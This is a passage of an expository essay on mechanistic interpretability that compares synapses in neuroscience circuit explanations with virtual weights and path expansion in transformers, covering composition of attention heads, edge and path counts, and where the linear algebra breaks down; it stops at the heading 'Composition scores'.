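# Path expansion and virtual weights as the transformer counterpart of synaptic connectivity

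## Synapses in circuit explanations, and the parts of a transformer

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a trained neural network by working out what its internal parts compute and how they affect one another. Most of this work now concerns transformers, the type of network behind large language models, and its explanations usually take the form of circuits. Neuroscience also uses this term, for a set of neurons and the synapses between them, which are the junctions through which one neuron excites or inhibits another. Most pairs of parts in a transformer have no obvious equivalent of a synapse between them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) proposed a substitute, the virtual weight, which a researcher calculates by multiplying matrices stored in the model. Whether virtual weights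 can support a circuit explanation depends on what synapses contribute to such explanations and on how a transformer moves information from one layer to another.

### Two views of how brains produce cognition

The physiologist Charles Sherrington explained reflexes by tracing nerve cells and the connections between them. Many neuroscientists expect the same method to explain cognition. In 2021, David Barack and John Krakauer called this expectation the Sherringtonian view. They defined it as the view that an explanation of a cognitive ability should first cite specific nodes and the weighted connections between them.

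The Sherringtonian view can be stated at two of the levels of analysis that the vision scientist David Marr proposed. A 2024 paper by He, Achterberg and colleagues illustrates Marr's levels with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it works on decimal digits, starting with the least significant and carrying when a sum reaches ten. At the implementational level, it contains gears or silicon. The Sherringtonian account at the algorithmic level consists of nodes, weighted connections, and a transfer function that turns each node's total input into an output. At the implementational level, the nodes are neurons and the connections are synapses, and the account also includes cell types, neurotransmitters and local anatomy. Because the algorithmic description can leave the biology out, it applies equally well to an artificial network.

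Their three-cell example shows how much the explanation depends on the weights. Cells A and B each output 1 when active and 0 otherwise. Both connect to cell C, A with a weight of −1 and B with a weight of +1, and C fires when the absolute value of its summed input exceeds 0.5. If only one of A and B is active, the sum is −1 or +1 and C fires. If both are active, the sum is 0 and it does not, so C computes "one or the other but not both". If B's weight is changed to −1, the sum when both are active is −2, so C fires in that case too and computes an ordinary "or".

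A larger example comes from experiments in which a monkey watches a field of dots, some drifting together and the rest moving at random, and reports the direction of drift by moving its eyes to one of two targets. Neurons in area MT, a region of visual cortex, respond to the speed and direction of moving stimuli. They project to the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where activity climbs as the dots move and peaks just before the eye movement. In the usual circuit model, LIP cells that favour the right-hand target receive the output of right-preferring MT cells minus that of left-preferring ones and add up this difference over time. A second group does the same for the left, and the first group to reach a threshold determines the choice. Reversing the sign of the input from MT to LIP would make the model pick the wrong target. Later recordings have complicated this account, because many LIP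 neurons do not show this accumulation individually, and the pattern appears only when experimenters combine the activity of many cells.

The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, starts from the combined activity of a population of neurons. It treats a cognitive state as a point in a space that the population implements, and cognition as movement through that space or transformation from one space to another. An MT cell matters because its activity helps determine the point's position, and much the same trajectory appears when experimenters sample different cells. Barack and Krakauer favour this view. They accept that synapses give rise to the population's activity, but they place the wiring one step further back in the explanation. In the same way, a ball's speed explains why a window breaks, and the throw explains the speed. One difficulty is that brains have highly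 specialised wiring, which would be odd if cognition depended on it only indirectly. CCN's *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023), a workshop at which both men spoke, left open whether the two views could merge.

### Mechanistic interpretability as a Sherringtonian programme

Research on artificial networks has adopted the same division. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) classed mechanistic interpretability as Sherringtonian because it explains networks through connections between neurons or features. They modelled their own programme on the Hopfieldian view, so they look for patterns in a model's activity that represent concepts such as honesty, and they set aside lower-level mechanisms.

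The classification was partly a criticism, because Zou and colleagues doubted that circuits could fully explain a network even in principle. They cited experiments on residual networks, which are image models that pass information between layers by addition, as transformers do. These networks kept working after researchers removed entire layers. This evidence seems too weak for their conclusion, since a circuit with several parallel routes would also survive the loss of one. The experiments are evidence mainly against explanations that depend on a single indispensable chain.

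Anyone who accepts the classification still has to say what the synapses are. This was fairly easy for the image classifiers used in much of the early work. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network whose neurons take their input from the layer before. They defined a circuit as a set of features and the weighted edges between them in the original network. In one case, they used the weights between earlier and later curve detectors to work out a method for detecting curves. Strong positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so an early detector firing at any point on it excites the later one. When they set weights by hand to match this description, the resulting units behaved much like the originals.

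Voss, Cammarata and colleagues pointed out in *Visualizing Weights* (2021) that researchers studying artificial networks have an advantage over neuroscientists, because a network's file gives the value of every weight. A map of the brain's connections shows which weights are non-zero, but not whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly. A transformer's file also gives every weight, but these are not weights between distant parts of the model.

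### The parts of a transformer

A decoder-only transformer, the usual design for language models, predicts the next piece of text from the pieces before it. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) lists the sizes used here, which are those of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model on which researchers still test their methods. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, from a vocabulary of 50,257. An embedding matrix gives each token a vector of 768 numbers, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each of the twelve layers then adds vectors of the same length to the stream. Finally, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector at each position into 50,257 scores, or logits, one for each possible next token.

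Each layer contains a set of attention heads and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP). If $x_i$ is the stream at position $i$, the layer computes

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_h h(\mathrm{LN}(x))_i, \qquad x_i'' = x_i' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(x_i')),$$

where the sum runs over the heads and LN stands for layer normalization.

Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. GPT-2 small has 12 in each layer, and each head has four matrices. The query and key matrices reduce the stream at every position to vectors of 64 numbers. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$, which must be the same position or an earlier one, gives a score. A softmax function converts the scores for position $i$ into positive numbers $A_{ij}$ that sum to one, and these numbers form the attention pattern. The value matrix $W_V$ extracts another 64 numbers from each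 position, and the output matrix $W_O$ maps their weighted sum back to the full width of the stream:

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j .$$

The four matrices stay the same whatever the text. The head computes the pattern afresh for every input.

The MLP works on each position separately. One matrix maps the 768 numbers of the stream onto 3,072 neurons, each neuron applies a nonlinear function, and a second matrix maps the results back to 768 numbers. Each neuron therefore has 768 input weights and 768 output weights, all connecting it to the stream. Many recent models replace the MLP with a collection of "experts" and send each token to a few of them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 128 experts per block for the larger model and 32 for the smaller.

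Layer normalization rescales the residual stream before the heads or the MLP use it. In GPT-2 it subtracts the mean of the numbers at each position and divides by their standard deviation. The divisor depends on everything in the stream at that position, so the same contribution from an early layer can count for more on one input than on another. Elhage and colleagues leave normalization out of their equations because, they argue, one can merge all of it except this variable scale into the neighbouring weights.

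### Why no stored matrix links layer 3 to layer 20

The smaller gpt-oss model has 24 layers, according to *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), and its stream is 2,880 numbers wide. Suppose a head in layer 20 depends on something that the MLP block in layer 3 adds to the stream. The MLP block's output matrices write to the stream, and the head's query, key and value matrices read from it. Every weight matrix in the layers has the stream on one side, so the model file contains no table of weights directly connecting the MLP block to the head.

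The influence travels by addition. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) describes ordinary residual addition as accumulating each update with a fixed coefficient of one. The stream that enters layer 20 is then the embedding plus whatever the 19 earlier layers have added:

$$x^{(20)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{19} \delta^{(l)} .$$

Layer 3's contribution remains in that sum unless an intervening layer cancels it by adding its negative. The sum also contains the outputs of 1,216 attention heads, 64 from each layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) observes that because the contributions are additive, any component's output can influence any later component, however many layers separate them.

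Each MLP layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so wiring two of these layers directly together would take about 9.4 million weights. Wiring all 66 pairs of layers would take some 623 million, more than seven times the 85 million weights in all the model's attention and MLP matrices. A shared stream avoids the need for these extra weights, but it gives researchers no labelled connections to follow. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the stream, along with all the matrices that touch it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged (normalization aside), so a single coordinate of the stream need not mean anything. Virtual weights provide such connections, and *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) treats them as the reason why edges between components are meaningful at all.

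Some of the newest models depart from the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a stream several times the usual width, with a matrix that mixes its parallel parts from layer to layer. Kimi (2026) reports that Kimi K3 uses attention residuals, in which a block receives an average of earlier outputs weighted by their content, so the coefficient between layer 3 and layer 20, for example, changes with the input. *GHC* (2026) reports that several other recent models use a simpler design whose parallel streams do not mix, so each stream remains a plain sum.

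### Neurons, features and superposition

The choice of nodes is as unsettled as the choice of connections. Many single neurons respond to unrelated things, so they may not be the right nodes, even though they look like the natural match for nerve cells. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the one weight between them amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider individually.

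Researchers therefore often use features as nodes. A feature is a direction in activation space (a particular combination of neurons or stream coordinates) that represents one interpretable property. They usually find features by training a sparse dictionary, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as the sum of a few directions from a long list. Features are hard to place in Zou and colleagues' classification because a direction that runs across hundreds of units resembles a Hopfieldian population at least as much as a Sherringtonian cell.

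A network can also hold more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. These networks compress a list of feature values $f$ into a shorter vector $x = Wf$ and recover an estimate $f' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top x + b)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero (notation from *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, 2025). When most features were absent most of the time, a two-dimensional $x$ held five features, whose directions formed a pentagon.

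Features arranged in a pentagon interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so if all have unit length and one feature has the value 1, each of its two neighbours gets a value of cos 72°, or about 0.31, although neither is present. The two features on the far side get about −0.81, which ReLU removes, and a negative bias $b$ can remove the 0.31 as well. When several features are active at once, the errors add up and this correction can fail.

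Real transformers have far more to fit into the stream. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, at the middle of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the later layers. If the directions of two features overlap, the weight between them will be non-zero even if the model doesn't use it.

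### Five properties of a connection

Barack and Krakauer offer no test of what counts as a connection. The five properties below are an interpretation of the Sherringtonian account, based on what its explanation of the monkey's choice requires of the synapses between MT and LIP. They do not address how far wiring has actually explained animal behaviour, which is disputed.

1. The connection has identifiable endpoints. A synapse joins one particular cell to another, and an experimenter can in principle find both again. In a transformer the endpoints might be heads, neurons or features, and a connection that looks clear between two heads may turn into a tangle between their features.

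2. The system stores the connection's strength, and the strength lasts from one input to the next. MT cells connect to LIP cells when there are no dots on the screen. Learning changes synapses, but an explanation of a single choice treats them as constant. A transformer's weight matrices behave in the same way once training ends, and its attention patterns do not. Barack and Krakauer wrote that nobody had yet described how to compute by rapidly reconfiguring the connections between nodes. An attention head comes close to doing that, since every input produces a new set of links between positions.

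3. The strength predicts the effect on the receiver, in sign and roughly in size. In the three-cell example, anyone who knows the weights and the transfer function can work out what C will do. Between distant layers of a transformer, normalization and the nonlinear steps inside each component could break the relation between a large weight and a large effect.

4. An experimenter can remove the connection and leave the others in place. Deleting a head's output from the stream takes it away from every later component at once, which is closer to killing a cell than to cutting a synapse.

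5. Connections are sparse enough for the wiring to rule most possibilities out. The MT circuit explains a rightward choice because right-preferring cells excite one group of LIP cells and oppose the other. If every cell excited every other cell equally, the diagram would be compatible with almost any behaviour. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLP blocks, which form 11,298 pairs in which one can feed the other, and the architecture permits all of them. Voss and colleagues met a related problem in InceptionV1, where they concentrated on the largest weights and could not say how much the long tail of small ones mattered. For a transformer, the diagram can exclude something only if most of the permitted connections turn out to be too weak to affect the behaviour in question.

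## Deriving connections between distant layers from the architecture

Multiplying a later component's input matrix by an earlier component's output matrix gives a connection between the two, and repeating this through several components gives a path. The method is exact for some parts of the architecture but fails for others, which limits how well these connections can serve as a counterpart to synapses.

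### The virtual weight

Suppose that the neurons of an early MLP block have the activations $a$. The block's output matrix $W_O$ converts them into a vector $W_O a$, which the block adds to the stream. A later component multiplies the stream by its own input matrix, $W_I$. If $r$ stands for everything else in the stream, the later component receives

$$W_I(W_O a + r) = (W_I W_O)\,a + W_I r .$$

Elhage and colleagues call the entries of $W_I W_O$ virtual weights. The product does not depend on how many layers separate the two components. If both are MLP blocks, the matrix has a row for each receiving neuron and a column for each sending neuron. An attention head has three input matrices, for its queries, keys and values, so it has three sets of virtual weights with every earlier component.

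Each entry is the dot product of the direction in which one neuron writes and the direction in which another reads. For example, in a stream of three numbers, suppose a sender writes (1, 2, 0) when its activation is 1. A receiver that reads with the weights (0.5, 1, 0) gets 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2.5. A receiver that reads with (2, −1, 0) gets 2 − 2 = 0, although it uses the same two coordinates as the sender. Components can therefore share the stream without affecting one another if each reads in directions at right angles to those in which the others write.

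Rotating the stream, along with the matrices that touch it, leaves virtual weights unchanged. If $R$ is a rotation, so that $R^\top R$ is the identity matrix, each output matrix becomes $RW_O$ and each input matrix becomes $W_I R^\top$, and

$$(W_I R^\top)(R W_O) = W_I W_O .$$

For example, a quarter turn of the first two coordinates changes the sender's vector to (−2, 1, 0) and the first receiver's to (−1, 0.5, 0), but the virtual weight is still 2.5.

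Individual virtual weights are easiest to interpret when both ends are neurons, since each neuron applies its nonlinear function to one particular number. In contrast, one can rotate the 64 numbers in a GPT-2 head's value vector without changing the head's output, by making compensating changes to its value and output matrices. The virtual weights from one head to the value input of another form a 64 × 64 matrix whose individual entries therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Researchers can measure the size of the whole matrix or find the directions it passes on most strongly, but they cannot say that one head excites or inhibits the other, as they could of two nerve cells joined by a synapse.

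### A connection that another component cancels

The virtual weight covers the direct connection only. Suppose that a third component sits between the sender and the first receiver in the example, and that it reads with (0.2, 0.4, 0) and writes −(1, 2, 0). When the sender's activation is 1, the middle component's input is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1, so it adds (−1, −2, 0) to the stream. The receiver's total input is

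$$2.5 + 1 \times (-2.5) = 0 .$$

The first term is the direct virtual weight, 2.5. The second is the path through the middle component, whose strength is the virtual weight from the sender to the middle component (1) times the virtual weight from the middle component to the receiver (−2.5). The two terms cancel, so the sender has no net effect on the receiver, although the direct weight stays at 2.5 whatever the middle component does. An otherwise identical receiver placed before the middle component would still get the full 2.5.

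Elhage and colleagues found hints that real models contain components like the middle one, whose input and output weights point in exactly opposite directions. In some MLP neurons, these weights are nearly opposite. Some heads attend mostly to the current token and write back something close to the negative of what they read. These components may be clearing space in the stream for later layers, perhaps only under certain conditions. For example, a neuron that outputs nothing when its input is negative would cancel the sender's positive signals and leave its negative ones unchanged. A large virtual weight is therefore weak evidence of influence until someone has also examined the indirect routes.

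### Expanding a one-layer model

Path expansion lists all the routes at once. The simplest useful case is a transformer with one layer of attention heads, no MLP, and no normalization or biases. A compact notation keeps track of what happens across positions and what happens within each vector. Let $A \otimes W$ stand for mixing the positions according to $A$ and multiplying the result at each position by $W$:

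$$\big[(A\otimes W)\,x\big]_i = W\sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j .$$

A head with attention pattern $A^h$ is then $A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h$, where $W_{OV}^h = W_O^h W_V^h$. The operation $\mathrm{Id}\otimes W$ applies $W$ at each position without moving anything between positions. Composing two operations multiplies their corresponding factors, so $(A_2\otimes W_2)(A_1\otimes W_1) = A_2A_1\otimes W_2W_1$.

The model embeds the tokens with $W_E$, adds the heads' outputs to the stream, and unembeds the total with $W_U$:

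$$T = (\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_U)\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_h A^h\otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)(\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_E).$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$T = \mathrm{Id}\otimes W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h\otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big).$$

The expansion turns a product with one factor for each stage into a sum with one term for each route from the input tokens to the logits. With 12 heads, there are 13 terms.

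The first term is the direct path, which takes a token's embedding straight to the unembedding. It moves no information between positions, so it can only help predict the next token from the current one. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack", which "Obama" often follows.

The matrix $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ in each of the other terms is the head's OV circuit. It has a column for every token the head might attend to and a row for every token the model might predict. Each entry is the amount the column's token adds to the logit of the row's token if the head attends fully to the column's token. The QK circuit is $W_E^\top W_{QK}^h W_E$, where $W_{QK}^h = W_Q^{h\top} W_K^h$. Apart from a constant scale and any information about position, its entries are the attention scores for every pair of an attending token and a token it may attend to. The softmax turns these scores into $A^h$.

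With GPT-2 small's vocabulary, each of these tables would have about 2.5 billion entries, all derived from the embedding and unembedding matrices and the head's 196,608 weights. Having two separate tables also restricts what a head can do. The QK circuit links the earlier token to the current one, and the OV circuit links the earlier token to the prediction, but no table links all three. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at" must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. They often found such errors in their models.

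The attention pattern $A^h$ appears as a constant in the expansion, although the head computes it from the text. Elhage and colleagues justify this with a thought experiment in which the model is run twice. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second uses the recorded patterns in place of those the heads would compute. With the attention patterns fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, and the sum over paths is exact.

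### Two layers and three kinds of composition

A second attention layer adds one more bracket to the product. Let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be the sets of heads in the two layers. The expansion is

$$T = \mathrm{Id}\otimes W_UW_E + \sum_{h\in H_1\cup H_2} A^h\otimes \big(W_UW_{OV}^hW_E\big) + \sum_{h_1\in H_1}\sum_{h_2\in H_2} A^{h_2}A^{h_1}\otimes \big(W_UW_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}W_E\big).$$

The first two groups of terms are familiar from the one-layer model. Each term in the last group passes through a head in each layer. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair of heads a virtual attention head. It has its own attention pattern, $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$, and its own OV matrix, $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$. If both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. If the second head gives a position 0.5 of its attention, and the first head at that position gives 0.4 to an earlier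 token, this route carries information from the earlier token with a weight of 0.2.

Virtual heads need no parameters beyond those of the ordinary heads. Two layers with 12 heads each have 144 virtual heads, one for each pair of heads, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the depth. Elhage and colleagues thought this might make virtual heads useful for small tasks that do not justify a whole head, such as checking whether a text is in the first or third person. However, they found by ablation that virtual heads mattered little in a small two-layer model.

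In V-composition, one head's output becomes part of a later head's values through the virtual weights $W_V^{h_2}W_O^{h_1}$, which affects what information the later head moves. The result is called a virtual head. In Q-composition and K-composition, the earlier head's output goes into the later head's queries or keys, through $W_Q^{h_2}W_O^{h_1}$ or $W_K^{h_2}W_O^{h_1}$, which affects where the later head attends.

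Neither Q- nor K-composition has a term of its own in the expansion of the logits. Their effects are inside $A^{h_2}$, which the expansion holds constant. To find them, one has to expand the attention scores separately. A second-layer head at position $i$ scores position $j$ by applying its QK matrix to the stream at both places, and each of these vectors is already a sum of the token's embedding and the first-layer heads' outputs. Writing $e_i$ for the embedding at position $i$,

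$$s_{ij} = \Big(e_i + \sum_{g\in H_1} W_{OV}^{g}\sum_m A^{g}_{im}e_m\Big)^{\!\top} W_{QK}^{h_2}\Big(e_j + \sum_{k\in H_1} W_{OV}^{k}\sum_n A^{k}_{jn}e_n\Big).$$

Both brackets expand, one on the query side and the other on the key side, which gives four kinds of term:

| Query side | Key side | Matrix between token embeddings | Terms with 12 first-layer heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Embedding | $W_{QK}^{h_2}$ | 1 |
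| Head $g$ | Embedding | $W_{OV}^{g\top}W_{QK}^{h_2}$ | 12 |
| Embedding | Head $k$ | $W_{QK}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{k}$ | 12 |
| Head $g$ | Head $k$ | $W_{OV}^{g\top}W_{QK}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{k}$ | 144 |

A first-layer head would have only the first row. The second row contains Q-composition alone, the third K-composition alone, and the fourth both. If head $k$ copies information from the previous token, the third row lets the second-layer head compare the current token with the token just before position $j$. Induction heads use this comparison to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

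These terms add up in the score, but not in the share of attention each position gets. If a head has two positions to attend to and their scores are equal, each gets half of its attention. An extra term that adds 2 to one score raises that position's share to 0.88. If the position already had 0.99 of the attention, the same term would raise its share only to about 0.999. The same virtual weight can therefore have very different effects on what the head moves.

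### Edges and paths

An edge is one direct connection, and a path is a chain of edges. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) distinguishes two equivalent ways to redraw the standard architecture, one based on edges and the other on paths. The "factorized" form draws every component as taking input from every previous one, while the "treeified" form draws every path from input to output separately.

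With frozen attention, a path through an attention-only model either goes through one of the $H$ heads in each layer or skips that layer, so $L$ layers give $(1+H)^L$ paths. GPT-2 small without its MLPs has 12 layers of 12 heads, which give $13^{12}$ paths, or about $2.3\times 10^{13}$. Its 144 heads have only 9,504 edges between them. Doubling the depth to 24 layers raises the number of edges to 39,744, roughly four times as many, because the number of edges grows with the square of the number of heads. The number of paths rises to about $5\times 10^{26}$.

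Published counts of edges depend on what the researchers treat as a separate input. The 156 heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small form 11,298 ordered pairs, but *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) scores 32,491 edges in the same model, and *MechRL* (2026) gives roughly 32,000. The larger figure comes from counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately and adding nodes for the embedding and the final output. Of the 32,491 edges, 31,320 go into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the output. Researchers can test this many edges one by one, but there are too many paths to test that way.

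Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, derived the sum over attention paths before Elhage and colleagues, who credit them with finding the same structure. They indexed each path by the head it uses in every layer, with 0 for a skipped layer, and counted the paths that go through exactly $l$ heads as

$$\binom{L}{l}H^l .$$

For the 12-by-12 model, this gives one path of length 0, 144 of length 1, and 9,504 of length 2. More than three quarters of all paths run through 11 or 12 heads.

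These long paths may contribute little. Dong and colleagues proved that, without skip connections or MLPs and under a condition on the size of the weights, the output of an attention network converges doubly exponentially with depth to a matrix in which every token position has the same vector. They concluded that attention networks with skip connections rely heavily on short paths. If so, most of the $2.3\times 10^{13}$ terms do not matter in practice, although their number alone does not determine which short paths matter or whether many negligible terms add up to a significant contribution.

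### Virtual weights share their factors

Once calculated, a virtual weight looks like an ordinary weight, but the model does not store it separately. The 9.4 million virtual weights between two of GPT-2 small's MLP blocks are calculated from the first block's output matrix and the second's input matrix, which together hold about 4.7 million parameters.

The product also has a rank of at most 768, the width of the stream, so its 3,072 columns are all linear combinations of at most 768 independent ones. A stream of width one shows the effect of this restriction. Suppose two senders write the numbers $c_1$ and $c_2$, and two receivers read with the weights $d_1$ and $d_2$. The four virtual weights are $d_1c_1$, $d_1c_2$, $d_2c_1$ and $d_2c_2$. If the first three are 2, 4 and 3, the last has to be 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, and it can't change unless at least one of the others does.

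The same thing happens at full size, although the weights can vary in more ways. Changing one sending neuron's output weights generally alters its virtual weights with neurons across the other block. To alter only one virtual weight, the change would have to be at right angles to the input weights of the other 3,071 receiving neurons, but those vectors generally span all 768 dimensions, so no such change exists. Adjusting both matrices together does not help either, because changing a single entry of their product would normally raise its rank to 769.

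An MLP block uses the same output matrix for its connections to every later component, and the same input matrix for its connections from every earlier one. Fewer than 57 million parameters determine all 623 million virtual weights between GPT-2 small's MLP blocks. Editing a transformer's stored matrices therefore cannot normally change one virtual weight alone, whereas in the three-cell example of a Sherringtonian explanation, cell B's weight to C changed from +1 to −1 while A's weight stayed the same. To remove a single connection, an experimenter has to intervene on the activity while the model runs, taking the sender's contribution out of one receiver's input and leaving it in the stream for the others.

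Shared factors also make a large entry harder to interpret. Training adjusts each stored matrix to suit all the connections it takes part in, so some virtual weights may be by-products of others that the model needs, and the algebra does not distinguish the two kinds.

### Where the algebra stops being exact

The sum over paths assumes fixed attention, which holds for only one text at a time. A head-to-head path therefore combines a permanent part, the product of OV matrices, with a temporary part, the product of attention patterns. Only the permanent part resembles the lasting strength of a synapse.

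Layer normalization also depends on the input, because it divides by a number that varies with the input and so cannot be merged into the neighbouring weights. Since multiplying by a single number commutes with every matrix on a path, Elhage and colleagues treat this division as a reweighting of all the paths that pass through that normalization. They note that paths through different sets of layers are then no longer easy to compare. In the expansion by Dong and colleagues, normalization likewise leaves the form of the sum unchanged but makes the weight matrices depend on the input.

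In the three-component example, if normalization divides the middle component's input by 2, that component receives 0.5 instead of 1 and writes −(0.5, 1, 0), which cancels only half of the sender's signal. The receiver's input, before its own normalization, is then 2.5 − 1.25 = 1.25. The stored weights are unchanged, but whether the connection has any net effect depends on what else is in the stream. Elhage and colleagues suggested training models with batch normalization, which uses fixed statistics once training ends and so merges completely into the weights.

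MLP blocks set a harder limit, though the expansion still reaches their inputs. A neuron's pre-activation is the number it receives before applying its nonlinear function. In a one-layer model, again without normalization and biases, the pre-activations of an MLP with input matrix $W_I$ are

$$a_{\mathrm{pre}} = \mathrm{Id}\otimes W_I W_E + \sum_h A^h\otimes \big(W_I W_{OV}^h W_E\big).$$

This is the formula for the logits with $W_I$ in place of $W_U$. The first term measures how strongly each token excites or inhibits a neuron at its own position, and the other terms measure the same for tokens that a head attends to. On the output side, $W_U W_O$ gives each neuron's direct effect on the logits. For neurons in a model's last MLP block, this is their whole effect, apart from the final normalization.

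The same expansion between one MLP block and the next gives each pair of neurons several connections. One runs through the residual stream at a single position, and each attention head in between adds another that runs across positions. In GPT-2 small, 13 matrices of virtual weights therefore link two consecutive MLP blocks. If three attention layers lie between the blocks, there are $13^3$, or 2,197, ignoring the intervening MLPs. Elhage and colleagues compare this to a convolutional image network, where two neurons have a separate weight for each relative position. In a transformer, the attention heads take the place of the relative positions.

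The matrix product cannot continue through the neurons because a nonlinear function of a sum generally differs from the sum of the function applied to each term. If one path contributes −2 to a ReLU neuron and another contributes 3, the neuron outputs 1. Applying ReLU to each contribution separately gives 0 and 3, which add up to 3. There is no unique way to divide the output of 1 between the paths. Transcoders, which are trained substitutes for MLP blocks, make some of these interactions easier to follow but do not remove the problem.

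Earlier work on image models ran into the same obstacle. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, proposed an "unraveled view" in which a network of $n$ residual blocks has $2^n$ paths, because a signal can enter or skip each block. For two blocks $f_1$ and $f_2$ with input $y_0$, the output is

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0+f_1(y_0)\big).$$

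Two of the four paths meet inside $f_2$, and they separate into two terms only if $f_2$ is linear. An anonymous reviewer of the paper for NIPS (2016) raised this objection and said that without linearity the number of terms grows only in proportion to depth. In *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) also limit the exact sum of $2^L$ terms to linear networks, although they note that the gradients still have an exponential expansion.

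Paths can be separated without assuming that their contributions add up. The Treeify procedure in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) duplicates every component whose output goes to more than one place, until each path has its own copy of the input. If every copy receives the same input, the enlarged network computes exactly what the original does, even when it contains nonlinear functions. Researchers can then change the input on one path and leave the rest unchanged. The resulting change in output measures what that path contributes given all the others, rather than a separate term in a sum.

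Another approach approximates the nonlinear blocks. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, expand the network as a series in which the terms for pairs of blocks have the form $F_j'(z)F_i(z)$, where $F_i(z)$ is the earlier block's response to the embedded input $z$ and $F_j'(z)$ is the later block's slope at $z$. The later block therefore acts as a matrix again, but one that depends on the input. The approximation can also be poor when contributions are large. In the ReLU example, the slope at −2 is 0, so the expansion to this order gives an output of 0 when the true value is 1.

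Chen and colleagues use jets, which generalise this kind of series, and keep a separate remainder for what the series leaves out. Adding higher-order terms does not generally eliminate the remainder, so they describe their expansions as ways of rewriting a model rather than approximating it. In their experiments, the expanded terms could still come close to the direction of the model's actual logits. This makes the method useful for studying particular models, but it does not give the constant path strengths found in the linear case.

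Nonlinearity also complicates scores for single edges. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* considers two edges that enter the same component, and small interventions that change its input by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. Making both changes at once has an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects by approximately

$$\Delta_1^\top Q\,\Delta_2 ,$$

where $Q$ contains the second derivatives of the measured behaviour with respect to that input. If this quantity is large, no list of independent edge scores can describe what the two edges do together.

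### Overlapping paths and the ensemble objection

Veit and colleagues also argued that a residual network behaves like an ensemble, a collection of models whose outputs are combined. Their main evidence came from removing blocks after training. In a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks, deleting almost any one block had little effect on image classification accuracy, while deleting any layer of a 15-layer network without skip connections reduced accuracy to chance. Removing one block from the residual network eliminates half of its paths, and removing ten leaves about one in a thousand. The error rose smoothly as they removed more blocks, as expected if the remaining paths can work without the others.

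Another NIPS reviewer's explanation was simpler: each block adds little compared with the total, so losing one makes little difference. The reviewer also compared the unraveled view to multiplying out $(1+x_1)(1+x_2)\cdots(1+x_n)$. The result has $2^n$ terms but is hardly more complicated, since $n$ numbers still determine it.

In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016), Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber questioned how a block could work in so many different subnetworks when its input differs in each. They proposed that successive blocks refine the same estimate, so removing one block leaves a slightly worse estimate that the next block can still use. Tests on a 50-layer network were consistent with this in three of its four stages, where the average difference between a block's estimate and the final one was close to zero. The robustness that Veit and colleagues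 observed therefore does not show that paths work independently.

The algebra gives a more direct reason to doubt it, because the paths share parameters. In the 12-by-12 attention model, each head lies on one thirteenth of the paths, about $1.8\times 10^{12}$. All $2.3\times 10^{13}$ paths use the same 144 OV matrices, which contain about 14 million parameters, so there are more than a million paths for each parameter. Dong and colleagues accordingly describe the members of their ensemble as interdependent, and Dherin and Munn call the comparison with an ensemble inexact because of this sharing. With attention frozen, the paths' contributions to the logits add up exactly. But changing a head's weights changes every path through that head, and if attention is not frozen, the change can also alter the attention patterns that weight paths through later heads.

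## Evidence from the weights alone

To read a transformer as a wiring diagram, a researcher has to work out from the weights alone which virtual weights matter and what they do. Researchers first tried this in small attention-only models, where it worked fairly well. It has worked much less well for virtual weights between features, where a large weight may have no useful function.

### Composition scores

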